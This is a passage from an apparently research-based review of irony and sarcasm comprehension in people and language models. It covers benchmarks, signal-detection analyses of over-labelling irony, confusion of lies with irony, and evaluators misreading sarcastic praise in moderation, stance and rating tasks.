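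The 7-year-olds' near-perfect scores for ironic criticism are also far higher than those in the study by Zhao and colleagues, where children of the same age identified the criticism in 44% of their answers. The tasks differed in several ways, including the questions asked and whether the stories were written or recorded. Each study is therefore better evidence of which remarks are harder than of what a 7-year-old can understand.

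### How often adults miss irony

Adults make few mistakes when a story makes the irony obvious. Before testing children, Zhao and colleagues gave their stories to 48 university students, who answered every question correctly. Adults make more mistakes when the irony is less obvious. Bruntsch and Ruch cite a study in which college students got 5.6% of the easiest items wrong and 24.1% of the hardest.

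These readers knew from a story what had happened. People reading a stranger's post online often lack that context, and they can't hear the writer's tone of voice. If a post calls someone "very considerate" for making a loud noise at night, the mention of the noise gives readers a reason to doubt the praise, but a post that only says "Very considerate" could be thanks or a complaint.

Researchers have often collected examples of irony by searching social media for posts tagged as sarcastic by their authors. Zeng and Li report that, in the worst case, trained linguists found only 16% of posts tagged #sarcasm to be unambiguously sarcastic. The linguists didn't necessarily misread the rest, since some authors may have used the tag loosely and others may have been sarcastic in a way that only their friends could recognise. But the figure shows how hard it can be to tell an author's stance from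 the text alone. An evaluator that gets such a post wrong may lack the necessary information, as a human reader would.

### When the speaker is an AI

Readers are less likely to see irony in a remark if they think an AI made it. In *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, Rao, Wu and Cai (2025) had 59 Mandarin speakers read short written dialogues. In one, a person says, "I ate fried chicken all day today," and the reply is "You ate so healthily!" The researchers wrote all the replies, but told 30 participants that they came from a person and the other 29 that they came from an AI companion. Each participant read 40 ironic replies and later classified them.

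Participants who believed that a person had replied took about 70% of the ironic replies as irony and 15% as misunderstandings. Among those who believed that an AI had replied, the figures were 55% and 39%. When participants recognised a reply as ironic, they called it sarcastic rather than humorous about as often for the supposed AI as for the supposed person.

This is a reasonable way to read an AI's replies. Grice's explanation of irony assumes that the speaker could follow the rule but chose to break it. A reader who expects an AI to misunderstand people can put praise that doesn't fit the facts down to a misunderstanding, and may never look for a hidden criticism. The experiment can't show whether readers would be wrong to read an AI this way, because no AI wrote the replies.

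Electrodes on the participants' scalps recorded larger responses to ironic replies than to sincere ones in both groups. The difference was smaller for the supposed AI, both early on and between 450 and 900 milliseconds after the key word appeared. In the later period, the difference averaged 0.35 microvolts for the AI and 0.62 for the person. Rao and colleagues link the later response to the effort of rejecting the literal meaning and working out what the speaker intended.

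The classifications are clearer evidence than the brain recordings that readers' beliefs about the speaker affect how they interpret the same words. Within the AI group, the later difference in the recordings was also smaller among participants who considered AI more trustworthy, which the researchers interpret as a sign that those people understood the irony more easily. A smaller response could therefore mean either that readers tried less hard to find an intention or that they found it more easily.

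The participants in this study and in both 2026 studies of children were Mandarin speakers, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues mention a comparison in which Chinese adults rated sarcastic comments as less sarcastic than American adults did.

### What a test of irony has to vary

A test of this should first vary the outcome. If Ana says "A superb performance" after both good and bad plays, a reader who always takes her literally will be right only about the good ones. The outcome should also be hard to dispute. Ana might sincerely enjoy acting that Ben found dull, but she is unlikely to admire an actor for forgetting his lines.

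A test should also vary who knows about the outcome. Ana's remark works as irony if Ben saw the play and she knows he did. If she believes he missed it, she is more likely to be lying or sparing his feelings. If the reader learns that the play went badly but not what Ben knows, both readings are possible.

Irony can be easier to notice when it echoes an earlier statement, so some versions should include such a statement and others should not. For example, Ben might have promised Ana "a superb performance" before the play, or made no prediction. This matters especially for ironic praise, which is hard to distinguish from an insult if nobody has expressed a doubt for the speaker to mock.

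Finally, the speaker may have a motive to deceive. Suppose Ana and the director both saw his play go badly, but she wants a part in his next one and tells him this one was superb. She may be flattering him and hoping he believes her. Even without such a motive in the story, participants in the experiment by Rao and colleagues classified 8.5% of the ironic replies from the supposed person as merely polite.

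## Can language models recognise irony?

Language models recognise most irony when a text makes the facts plain, but they also mistake many other remarks for irony. They often label lies as ironic, because both lies and irony involve words that don't fit the facts. The best models of late 2026 are much better than those of 2025 at finding the hostility behind polite words in a television drama, but no better at detecting satire in one set of sentences.

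### Ten stories in fourteen versions

In *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Sun and Guan (2026) compared models with people on stories in which both the events and what the characters know are varied. They adapted ten short stories from an earlier psychology experiment. In one, Amy and Cathy sing in an opera, and Amy says afterwards, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." In another, a car breaks down on the way to dinner, and a passenger says, "At this rate we'll get there on time."

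Each story has 14 versions. Five of them vary the outcome, from long applause to booing. Three keep a bad outcome and add a surface cue: quotation marks around "superb", a line break before the remark, or the word "however". The other six also keep the bad outcome but change what the characters have said, know or want.

| Change | In the opera story |
|---|---|
| An earlier remark to echo | Cathy predicts "a superb performance" before the show |
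| Shared knowledge | The story states that both women know they sang badly |
| An uninformed listener (two versions) | Amy speaks to Bob, who missed the show; one version adds that he knows nothing about it |
| A lie (two versions) | Amy speaks to a strict director who may dismiss her; one version adds that she doesn't want to be blamed |

Each of 300 Chinese-speaking adults read 14 of the 140 texts and answered five questions about each on a seven-point scale. The researchers gave all 140 texts to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and DeepSeek-V3.1 (with and without step-by-step reasoning), and the models output a probability for each question. The table shows how often the answers were right.

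| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is the remark ironic? | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Does the speaker believe that things went well? | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| Does the speaker want the listener to think so? | 73.2% | 83.6% |
| Will the listener think so? | 76.2% | 82.3% |
| Does the speaker expect the listener to think so? | 76.0% | 84.1% |

The models did better than people on every question except the one about irony itself.

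### Sensitivity and criterion

A model can get irony wrong by missing it or by reporting it where there is none, and accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two. Guo and colleagues therefore used signal detection theory, which separates how well a rater can tell two things apart from how readily the rater reports one of them. The method starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of ironic texts that the rater calls ironic, and the false alarm rate is the share of other texts that the rater also calls ironic. From these it calculates

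d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. The first result, d′, is the rater's sensitivity, and a value of 0 means the rater can't tell ironic texts from other texts. The second, c, is the criterion, and a negative value means the rater leans toward calling texts ironic.

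People called 87% of the ironic texts ironic, and 38% of the others. The z values of these rates are 1.13 and −0.31, which give a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of −0.41. GPT-5 called 79 of the 80 ironic texts ironic, but also 41 of the 60 others. The z values of its rates are 2.24 and 0.48, which give a d′ of 1.76 and a c of −1.36.

The other models showed the same pattern. None missed more than one ironic text, and each labelled between 40 and 47 of the 60 non-ironic texts as ironic. Their criteria ranged from −1.34 to −1.64, so their main fault was labelling too many texts ironic.

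The models were also more sensitive than people by this measure, with d′ values from 1.62 to 2.07, but this is the weaker finding. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught just one more ironic text than Grok 4 and raised the same number of false alarms, yet their d′ values were 2.07 and 1.81. One more hit changes d′ a lot when a rater catches almost everything. The figure for people also pools 300 individuals, which would make people look less sensitive than they are if some flagged irony more readily than others.

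The models reported irony on little evidence. When the performance went smoothly and the audience clapped politely, their average irony rating was already 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Cathy sang one solo off-key, the average was above 0.9, and it stayed there for the worse outcomes. People's ratings rose gradually, from 0.09 for the best outcome to 0.85 for the worst. The gradual rise seems more sensible, since someone who calls a slightly flawed performance superb may just be generous.

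### When the speaker is lying

In the clearest lie, Amy tells the director that the performance was superb because she doesn't want to be blamed. The models recognised her intent. Their average rating of whether the speaker wants the listener to think well of the outcome rose from 0.14 in the ordinary ironic version to 0.91 in this one. People's ratings rose less, from 0.25 to 0.75.

A speaker who wants to be believed isn't being ironic, so the irony ratings should have fallen. People's ratings fell by 2.21 in log-odds, which cut the odds of irony by a factor of about nine. The models' ratings fell by only 0.83, which cut the odds by a factor of 2.3. A model rating of 0.94 would fall to about 0.87. Guo and colleagues call the models' weaker response "intent-irony decoupling".

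Part of the difference arises because the models' irony ratings for the original story started higher than people's, so they had to fall further to stop favouring irony. A rating of 0.94 that fell by as much as people's did would still be about 0.63.

The lies also account for much of the models' overall tendency to report irony, so the criterion and the lie result are largely the same finding. The paper's counts imply that its answer key treats six of the 14 versions as not ironic: the two with the best outcomes, the two with an uninformed listener and the two lies. The last four make up 40 of the 60 non-ironic texts. Every model wrongly called at least 40 of the 60 ironic, and at most 20 of those errors can have come from the best outcomes. At least half of each model's errors on these texts therefore involved an uninformed listener or a lie, and the low ratings for the best outcomes suggest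 that the real share was higher.

### Is a mechanism missing?

Guo and colleagues conclude that models imitate irony comprehension without the mental processes behind it. In their view, the models detect a conflict between the words and the situation but lack the second-order reasoning needed to tell irony from a lie.

Other research suggests that models rely on such conflicts. Wen and Tian (2025), in *Understanding ironic utterances*, found that ChatGPT-4o tended to rely on Grice's rule against saying what you believe to be false, which liars also break, and on inferences about the relationship between the speakers. *When Models Hear What They Expect* (2026) found a similar tendency in models that process speech. When the researchers added a transcript to a recording, the models wrongly reported sarcasm in a further 1 to 12% of the samples. The models' written reasoning described a contradiction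 between the literal words and a playful or drawn-out voice.

The claim about second-order reasoning is harder to accept. To test this ability, Guo and colleagues asked what the speaker expects the listener to think, and the models answered better than people did. The models had the information needed to recognise the lie, but it barely affected their irony ratings.

The answer key appears to count a text as ironic exactly when the speaker doesn't want the listener to think that things went well. If so, labelling a text ironic whenever a model said the speaker didn't want this would have been correct 83.6% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the models' direct answers about irony and 74.6% for people's.

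*World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, 2025) describes a similar system. It uses separate prompts to have a language model assess how positive the words are, how people would normally judge the situation, and whether the speaker seems to intend sarcasm, then combines the scores with a simple statistical formula. The system did better than earlier methods on standard sarcasm datasets, and the researchers found that it needed both the mismatch between words and situation and the speaker's apparent intention.

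The instructions in the experiment by Guo and colleagues may have contributed to the errors. The prompt defined the irony rating only as the probability of "irony or sarcasm". It also included an instruction to keep that rating consistent with the ratings of belief and intent whenever the words differ from the speaker's true attitude. A model could therefore treat any such difference as a sign of irony, even when the speaker is lying. The prompt also listed the irony rating first, so a model that followed this order would give it before rating belief and intent. This can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning before answering hardly changed DeepSeek's results.

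People don't always use "irony" in the narrow sense either. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) gave models a definition for labelling tweets that includes a gap between expectations and reality. By that definition, a disastrous evening that a singer reports as a triumph might well be ironic, even though she is lying.

The evidence on the theories of irony is mixed. Adding Cathy's prediction, which Amy could then echo, raised people's irony ratings but had little effect on the models'. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models don't process irony as an echo. But the models' ratings were already close to the maximum, so they had little room to rise. The researchers give the same explanation for why quotation marks affected the models less than people. The uninformed listener is a better test because it should lower the ratings. The models' ratings again changed too little.

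The results therefore show that these models' irony ratings depend too much on whether the words conflict with the facts and too little on what the speaker is trying to do. The models may still be able to work out the speaker's aim. A prompt that defined irony so as to exclude lies, and asked about intent first, would help to show whether the models misunderstand the word "irony" or fail to use their answer about intent when they rate it. Guo and colleagues point out that they had only ten basic stories, all in Chinese translation, and that every story relied on an obvious contrast between the remark and the situation. They didn't test drier kinds of irony.

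If an irony test contains no lies, only sincere and ironic remarks, a model can pass by checking the words against the facts. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 scored higher than people on irony, but a high score of this kind doesn't show that a model can tell irony from deception.

### Synthetic sarcasm and real comments

Stories written for an experiment describe what happened, which real posts often don't. *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?* (Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh, 2026) reports an extreme version of this gap. Its models were almost perfectly accurate on machine-generated sarcasm but did no better than random guessing on natural human language.

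Mahato and colleagues attribute the gap to shortcut learning. Machine-written text tends to be more predictable than human writing, and the models apparently relied on that predictability instead of the meaning. The evidence includes analysis of the models' internal representations and experiments that intervened on them, which is stronger support than accuracy figures alone. Their result is a good reason to distrust high scores on synthetic sarcasm.

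Other researchers have found that models do better than random guessing on real posts, so the failure that Mahato and colleagues found doesn't apply to every model and every kind of natural text. Gole and Miranskyy (2025), in *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance*, tested models on political comments from Reddit, half of them sarcastic. Without training on the task, a version of GPT-4 was right 70% of the time. Llama-2-13b, a small open model from 2023, reached 83% after training on such comments, about the same as an average person.

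GPT-4 also seems to have labelled too many of these comments sarcastic. Its F1 score, which combines the share of sarcastic comments it caught with the share of its "sarcastic" labels that were right, was 0.75. On a balanced set, that score and an accuracy of 70% imply that it caught roughly 90% of the sarcastic comments and mislabelled about half of the others.

The tendency varies by model and by prompt. *Enhancing Sentiment Classification and Irony Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a GPT model and a Gemini model on tweets from SemEval-2018, a standard irony dataset. The last two columns of this table show sensitivity and criterion, calculated from the paper's figures.

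| Model and prompt | Ironic tweets caught | Other tweets flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, basic prompt | 80% | 33% | 1.28 | −0.20 |
| GPT, several examples | 78% | 27% | 1.39 | −0.08 |
| GPT, step-by-step reasoning | 87% | 53% | 1.05 | −0.60 |
| Gemini, basic prompt | 99% | 94% | 0.77 | −1.94 |
| Gemini, several examples | 93% | 72% | 0.89 | −1.03 |
| Gemini, step-by-step reasoning | 88% | 63% | 0.84 | −0.75 |

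With the basic prompt, Gemini called nearly every tweet ironic, so its 99% hit rate is almost no evidence that it can recognise irony. GPT was only slightly biased toward calling tweets ironic. Step-by-step reasoning made GPT more likely to report irony and Gemini less likely, while examples moved both models closer to favouring neither answer.

A low threshold for labelling posts sarcastic is a bigger problem when irony is rare. Suppose 200 of 1,400 posts are sarcastic, and a model performs as GPT did with the basic prompt. It would catch 160 of the sarcastic posts but also flag 396 sincere ones, so about 71% of its "sarcastic" labels would be wrong. The same model would look fairly good on a balanced dataset.

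This may help explain an older result. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared eleven large language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, with smaller models trained on each of six datasets. The smaller models did better overall, although GPT-4, the best of the large models, beat RoBERTa, a strong smaller model, by 4.5 and 8.8 points on two datasets. The large models fell short most clearly on iSarcasmEval and Riloff, where only about one text in six or seven is sarcastic.

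The smaller models' scores don't necessarily reflect much understanding. In *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an F1 score of 0.660 on a set of ironic tweets and 0.730 on a sarcasm dataset. XLM-RoBERTa, a trained language model, scored only slightly higher, at 0.688 and 0.788. Since the simple classifier only counts words, most of the performance on these datasets is possible without modelling what a speaker knows or wants.

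### Intended and perceived sarcasm

Datasets also differ in who decides what is sarcastic. Some record intended sarcasm, which the writer labels, and others record perceived sarcasm, which readers judge. In iSarcasmEval, writers labelled their own texts, and the Reddit comments that Gole and Miranskyy used are also self-labelled. For the Riloff dataset, researchers collected tweets with and without a sarcasm tag, removed the tags and asked readers to decide which were sarcastic.

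As with posts tagged #sarcasm, readers may not be able to tell from the text what the author intended. On the Reddit comments, an average person matches the author's label only about 83% of the time. Perceived labels avoid this problem, but they mark a sarcastic remark as sincere if readers took it that way. For a judge that has to report what an author supports, the intended label is the right target, even if no reader could always infer it from the text.

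iSarcasmEval includes a second task that makes the author's intention easier to recover. Each author of a sarcastic text also wrote a plain version with the same message, and the model has to pick the sarcastic one of the two. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, gave both tasks to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It chose the sarcastic version 82% of the time, but when it had to label single texts, its F1 score for sarcasm was only 28 out of 100. If one text in seven is sarcastic, labelling every text sarcastic would score 25.

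The two scores use different scales, but comparing them is still informative. Exactly one text in each pair is sarcastic, so a model choosing between them doesn't have to decide how much evidence is enough to call a text sarcastic. Qwen3-8B could evidently detect some of the difference between sarcastic and plain wording, but couldn't use it to label texts reliably.

### Which kind of sarcasm?

In *Sarc7*, Gao, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 4 Maverick to name the type of sarcasm in short dialogues from MUStARD, an existing dataset. The models could label a remark as self-deprecating, brooding, deadpan, polite, obnoxious, raging or manic sarcasm, or as not sarcastic.

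Between 34% and 57% of the models' labels were right, depending on the model and prompt. The best F1 score, averaged so that rare types count as much as common ones, was 0.37, compared with 0.67 for a trained person labelling the same remarks. When models were uncertain, they often output "deadpan" or "not sarcastic".

Gao and colleagues define polite sarcasm as insincere compliments or excessive courtesy, such as "Wow, what an *interesting* outfit you've chosen." It is the closest of the seven to ironic criticism. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled only 10% of these remarks correctly. Prompting it to compare the emotion of the remark with that of the situation raised this to 33%, still below the 57% for human agreement.

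The emotion prompt also made Claude worse at recognising remarks that weren't sarcastic, with 66% correct compared with 91% for step-by-step reasoning. Some of the improvement on polite sarcasm may come from Claude calling more remarks sarcastic overall. The results also show that language models don't always tend to interpret remarks as ironic. With the step-by-step prompt, Claude was very good at recognising sincere remarks but poor at naming most kinds of sarcasm.

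A judge can mislabel the type of sarcasm and still get the speaker's stance right. If it calls an insincere compliment "deadpan" instead of "polite", it has still recognised that the speaker doesn't mean it. The low scores partly reflect how fine the categories are, since even trained people found brooding, deadpan and polite sarcasm hard to label consistently.

### Models released in 2026

Kang and colleagues' main test, published in October 2026, concerns mock politeness, which is polite in form but hostile in purpose. Their benchmark, ZhenhuanBench, uses dialogue from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort tells a newly pregnant rival that she is blessed to have conceived within days. Everyone present knows the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the congratulation implies that the child may not be his. The Empress notices the insult, but another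 consort thinks the praise is sincere.

The answers come from 47 hours of commentary on the series by a dedicated analyst. Models choose the speaker's real intention from four options, choose what a particular listener privately concludes from another four, and classify the remark as genuinely polite, mock polite or openly rude. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Speaker's intention | Listener's conclusion | Type of politeness |
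|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 50.4 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 59.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 70.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.4 | 67.9 | 77.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.5 | 78.8 | 89.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.2 | 79.6 | 89.6 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 33 |

GPT-5 was barely better than GPT-4o, but GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of both, especially at working out what a listener would conclude. That requires keeping track of who knows what, so the weakness that Guo and colleagues reported in 2025 models may be smaller now. ZhenhuanBench doesn't test that weakness directly, though, because it doesn't ask models to separate irony from lies. On a harder task, which asked models to describe every listener's reaction in their own words, GPT-6 Astra again did best, but an LLM judge gave it only 58.4 out of 100.

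Familiarity with the series may have helped some models. When Kang and colleagues renamed the characters without changing the dialogue, the accuracy of another 2026 model, Qwen3.8-Max, fell from 67.9% to 58.2% on 508 questions. The correct answers also depend mainly on one analyst's interpretation, although an English-language podcast or the original novel supports that interpretation for about two thirds of the questions.

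Extra reasoning had no consistent benefit here either. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from 58.4 to 68.4 overall when it reasoned at length, but Qwen3.8-Max did best with no reasoning. Adding a textbook definition of mock politeness to the prompt lowered scores by 5 to 16 points for all three models the researchers tried it on. Explaining a concept to a model therefore doesn't reliably help the model apply it, although a definition of use and mention did help GPT-4 in the study by Gligorić and colleagues.

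A model's correct answer to one question about a scene is also a poor predictor of whether it will answer the others correctly. Kimi-K2.6 answered an average of 65.5% of the questions about each scene correctly, but answered all of them correctly for only 42.9% of scenes. Kang and colleagues interpret such gaps as a lack of coherent understanding. If each scene had two questions and the answers were unrelated, the expected figure would be 0.655 × 0.655, or 42.9%. Some scenes had more than two questions, which would lower the expected figure a little. The answers were therefore not much more connected than they would be by chance. This resembles the gap between intent and irony in the stories by Guo and colleagues.

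*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026), which also appeared in October, found no such progress in newer models. It tested them on sentences that combine two or more languages. GPT-6 Astra was right 59.4% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 60.1%, compared with 61.2% for GPT-5. After training on the task, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B reached 67.7% and Gemma 3 27B 68.7%.

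The two benchmarks differ in language, genre and labels, so no single difference explains the contrast. Context is probably one factor, because ZhenhuanBench gives the model the scene and the cast, which help show why a compliment can't be sincere. A satirical sentence on its own may leave the model to guess what its author was reacting to. Training on labelled examples can also teach a small model what the annotators counted as satire, which GPT-6 Astra had to work out from the prompt.

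## Do evaluators misread ironic criticism when they label or score a text?

Some evaluators misread ironic criticism when they label a text. LLM judges make more mistakes on ironic statements than on plain ones, and smaller classifiers sometimes mistake sarcastic praise for support. There is much less evidence on scoring. No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether reward models, or LLM judges choosing the better of two answers, misread ironic criticism.

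### Harmful statements in approving words

The closest experiment concerns content moderation in Chinese. *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (Zhou, 2026) used 300 statements, each in formal, informal and ironic versions. The ironic versions use *yinyang*, a style common on Chinese social media in which the writer mocks a view while appearing to endorse it. For example, a formal claim that people from some region are dishonest might become warm congratulations on how well they look after other people's wallets.

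GPT-5.5, Kimi-K3, MiMo-V2.5 and two DeepSeek V4 models labelled each version as toxic, as discriminating against a group or as suspected misinformation. The models were wrong on 10.9% of the formal versions and 23.5% of the ironic ones, judged against the research team's labels. Irony made the odds of an error about six times as high for group discrimination and 1.8 times as high for toxicity, but there was no clear change for misinformation.

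In most of the errors, the models chose a milder label than the correct one, as would happen if they took the approving words at face value. But the models were asked to label the kind of harm, not what the author supported, so this is only indirect evidence that they misread the author's stance.

Error rates for four of the five models rose from 9–19% on formal statements to 20–42% on ironic ones. Kimi-K3's error rate was about 2.7% for all three versions, but Zhou can't tell whether it understood the irony or just gave nearly constant labels.

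Kimi-K3 may also have matched the team's labels so often because it shares some tendencies with the AI that drafted them. People reviewed the AI's draft labels. When three outside annotators labelled a sample of 102 texts, their majority vote matched the team's labels 78.4% of the time, far less often than Kimi-K3 did.

The annotators and the team disagreed mainly about irony. They agreed closely on formal and informal texts, with kappas of 0.911 and 0.824, but on only 52.9% of the 34 ironic texts in the sample, with a kappa of 0.299. The models' error rate on these ironic texts was 28.3% by the team's labels and 52.4% by the annotators' majority vote. Irony made errors more common by either standard, but we can't tell from this experiment how often the models were really wrong.

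### Naming irony in the prompt

Zhou also instructed models to label what the writer meant instead of the literal words. Across the four models that received this instruction (Kimi-K3 did not), the error rate on ironic texts fell from 28.8% to 19.2%. The instruction's key sentence, about irony, worked equally well alone. A general instruction to be careful lowered errors by only 2 points, which could be chance, so the benefit came from mentioning irony. Mentioning it may have led the models to analyze intent more closely, or it may have shown them which surface patterns to look for.

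This seems to conflict with Kang and colleagues' finding that a textbook definition of mock politeness made models less accurate. But Zhou's prompt specified which meaning to label, while a definition leaves the model to work out how it applies to the scene. The models also differed, since the two whose accuracy fell most with the definition had only 8 billion parameters.

When Zhou had the texts rewritten in formal language before labelling, errors rose by 21.9 points on the ironic versions, even though the rewrites scored 4.23 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. A formal rewrite can keep the literal claim of a sarcastic compliment but lose the mockery. That probably isn't the only problem, because errors also rose by 17.2 points on the informal versions. But some of those may have been ironic too. One of the two raters who checked them found irony in 26%, and the other found it in 58%.

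The models also mistook many harmless texts for harmful ones. Zhou gave them 80 harmless texts in the same ironic style, along with a "benign" option that the main experiment had lacked. They still flagged 60.2% of the texts as harmful, and 63.0% when given the irony instruction, though the small increase could be due to chance. A moderator using these models would understate the harm in some ironic attacks and flag a lot of harmless irony.

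### Sarcastic praise labelled as support

Stance labelling is a more direct test because the system has to identify which side the author is on. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 30 teams built systems to label Arabic tweets as for, against or neither. The targets were women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year. Opponents often wrote sarcastically, using overt praise, celebratory prayers or mock congratulations.

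Some systems took this praise literally and labelled the tweets as support, which is mistaking tone for endorsement in the strict sense. These systems were encoders, smaller language models trained to choose among fixed labels instead of writing text. Training them to recognise sarcasm as well as stance helped somewhat. The strongest LLMs did better when their prompts explained how people argue about these topics.

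Albalawi and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They looked through the systems' outputs after the competition but didn't systematically annotate the errors, and present their explanations as plausible, not definitive. The scores are consistent with their account. On the topic of women driving, the seven encoders the organisers tested for comparison scored from 0.56 to 0.66 out of 1. Three LLMs given no examples scored from 0.67 to 0.74, and the winning entry, a vote among six LLMs, scored 0.90. But LLMs have many other advantages over encoders, including knowledge of the topics.

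Sarcasm also caused errors on the school year, yet systems did better on average across the school year and electric cars than on women driving. The balance of opinion may partly explain this. About 70% of the tweets about the school year were against it, so a system that leaned toward "against" would get most of the sarcastic praise right without detecting the sarcasm. Opinion on women driving was evenly split, so that shortcut wouldn't have worked. The most widespread error in the competition, assigning a side to news reports and other neutral posts, had nothing to do with irony.

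*Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) found a similar difference between encoders and LLMs in classifying product reviews. The encoder mDeBERTa labelled 39 negative Japanese reviews as positive, and 97% of these expressed the complaint indirectly or framed it positively. LLMs correctly labelled 82% to 85% of the same reviews.

This comparison exaggerates the gap, because it includes only reviews that the encoder got wrong. The reviews were also polite or softened, not necessarily ironic. The LLMs had a different weakness in French, where each labelled 14 to 21 positive reviews as negative. Most of these contained words such as "but", "problem" or "unfortunately", although the reviewer was satisfied overall.

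### Can a classifier's confidence reveal the errors?

In *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, Shroff (2026) tested a version of RoBERTa trained to label the sentiment of tweets. The classifier's average confidence was 0.741 on 867 sarcastic tweets and 0.770 on 2,601 others. The difference is statistically reliable but too small to be much use to developers who want to catch misread sarcasm by sending low-confidence labels to a person. Given one random tweet of each kind, the classifier would be less confident about the sarcastic one only about 55% of the time (calculated from the published test statistic). The tweets had no sentiment labels, so the experiment couldn't show how often the classifier was wrong.

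A classifier can also learn to misread sarcasm from another model's labels. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) used an LLM to label stances in Reddit discussions of the Israel–Gaza war, then trained a smaller classifier on those labels. The LLM agreed with a human annotator 87% of the time, but the paper lists sarcasm, irony and implicit criticism among the cases where labelling is most subjective. If the LLM regularly mistook sarcastic praise for support, the smaller classifier would learn to do the same. Comparing the LLM's labels with the human's might not reveal this error, because the only annotator could have misread the same posts.

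One way around this problem is to learn the writer's position from somewhere other than the post. For *ControBench*, Ta, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected Reddit debates on Trump, abortion and religion, and took each user's position from the label users display beside their names. One post in the abortion debate argues, with deliberately flawed logic, that people can stop cancer by making cigarettes legal and accessible to all. The label shows the writer's side even if a reader doesn't recognize the irony, although Ta and colleagues warn that some users choose their labels ironically. *ControBench* doesn't report separate results for ironic posts.

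### Star ratings from disguised complaints

Evaluators also infer scores from text in which people sometimes disguise their criticism. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Chinese-language reviews on Google Maps, where some customers hide complaints in reviews that look neutral or favourable. In Chinese, "newspaper eat" sounds like "not tasty" when said quickly, and emoji for "spicy chicken" can mean "rubbish" because those two phrases also sound alike. A restaurant owner who relies on machine translation may miss these complaints.

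The CodedLang dataset has 7,744 reviews, 900 of which contain coded language. Five language models predicted each review's star rating from its text. The researchers tested the models on the coded reviews as written, with the coded phrases masked, and with those phrases decoded into ordinary Chinese. The table shows the mean squared error, for which lower is better. An error of 0.68 means a typical miss of about 0.8 stars.

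| Model | Reviews without code | Coded reviews | Code masked | Code decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 1.30 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.60 | 1.27 |

Every model did worse on coded reviews than on reviews without coded phrases, but these are different reviews, and the coded ones may be harder for other reasons. Comparing versions of the same reviews is more informative. The two small models, Llama and Qwen, did better without the coded phrases than with them, so the phrases evidently caused some of their errors. DeepSeek did much worse without the phrases and no better when they were decoded, which suggests that it already interpreted many of them correctly. GPT-5-mini did better when the phrases were decoded, so it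 had probably missed some of their meaning.

These figures don't show that the models mistook complaints for praise, because a squared error is the same whether a prediction is too high or too low. Some of the coded phrases are also favourable, including one that looks like "fried chicken" and means "super". The most common, which appears 102 times, is just a playful spelling of an everyday grammatical particle.

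Coded language also differs from irony in what the reader has to work out. A reader who knows that "newspaper eat" stands for "not tasty" can understand the complaint without considering whether the writer is sincere. In "A superb performance", every word has its ordinary meaning, and the reader has to judge whether the writer means it. A model could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

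### When recognising sarcasm gives the wrong score

An evaluator can also recognise sarcasm and still give the wrong score. In *The signal is the ceiling*, Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026) used GPT models to predict how baseball fans had rated their whole experience, from 0 to 10, in about 10,000 post-game surveys. The models saw only the fans' written comments. One fan wrote, "I appreciated waiting in the long concession lines," and claimed to have loved the strain in their neck. The model predicted a 3, but the fan had rated the experience a 10.

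The fan was sarcastic about the queues but delighted with the day. A model that took the words literally would have predicted a high rating and come closer to the truth by accident. A prediction of 3 could be a fair estimate of what the fan thought of the queues alone.

The model may not have noticed the sarcasm. Hong and colleagues don't show its reasoning for this case, and the mention of long lines and a sore neck might have lowered the predicted rating anyway. The models generally gave too much weight to complaints. With the best combination of model and prompt, 69% of predictions were within one point of the fan's rating, and 86% of the larger misses were too low. Accuracy also depended heavily on wording, with predictions within one point for 86% of comments with only positive keywords but 44% of those with only negative ones.

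The researchers work for Dimension Labs, whose data platform they used for the experiment, but they report that their improvements helped little. A revised prompt, which among other changes told the model not to penalise minor complaints too heavily, raised the share of close predictions from 67% to 69%. Switching to the newer GPT-5.2 brought it back to 67%. They think fans write about whatever stood out, such as a long queue, and then rate the day as a whole. If so, the comment doesn't contain the information the model would need to predict the rating.

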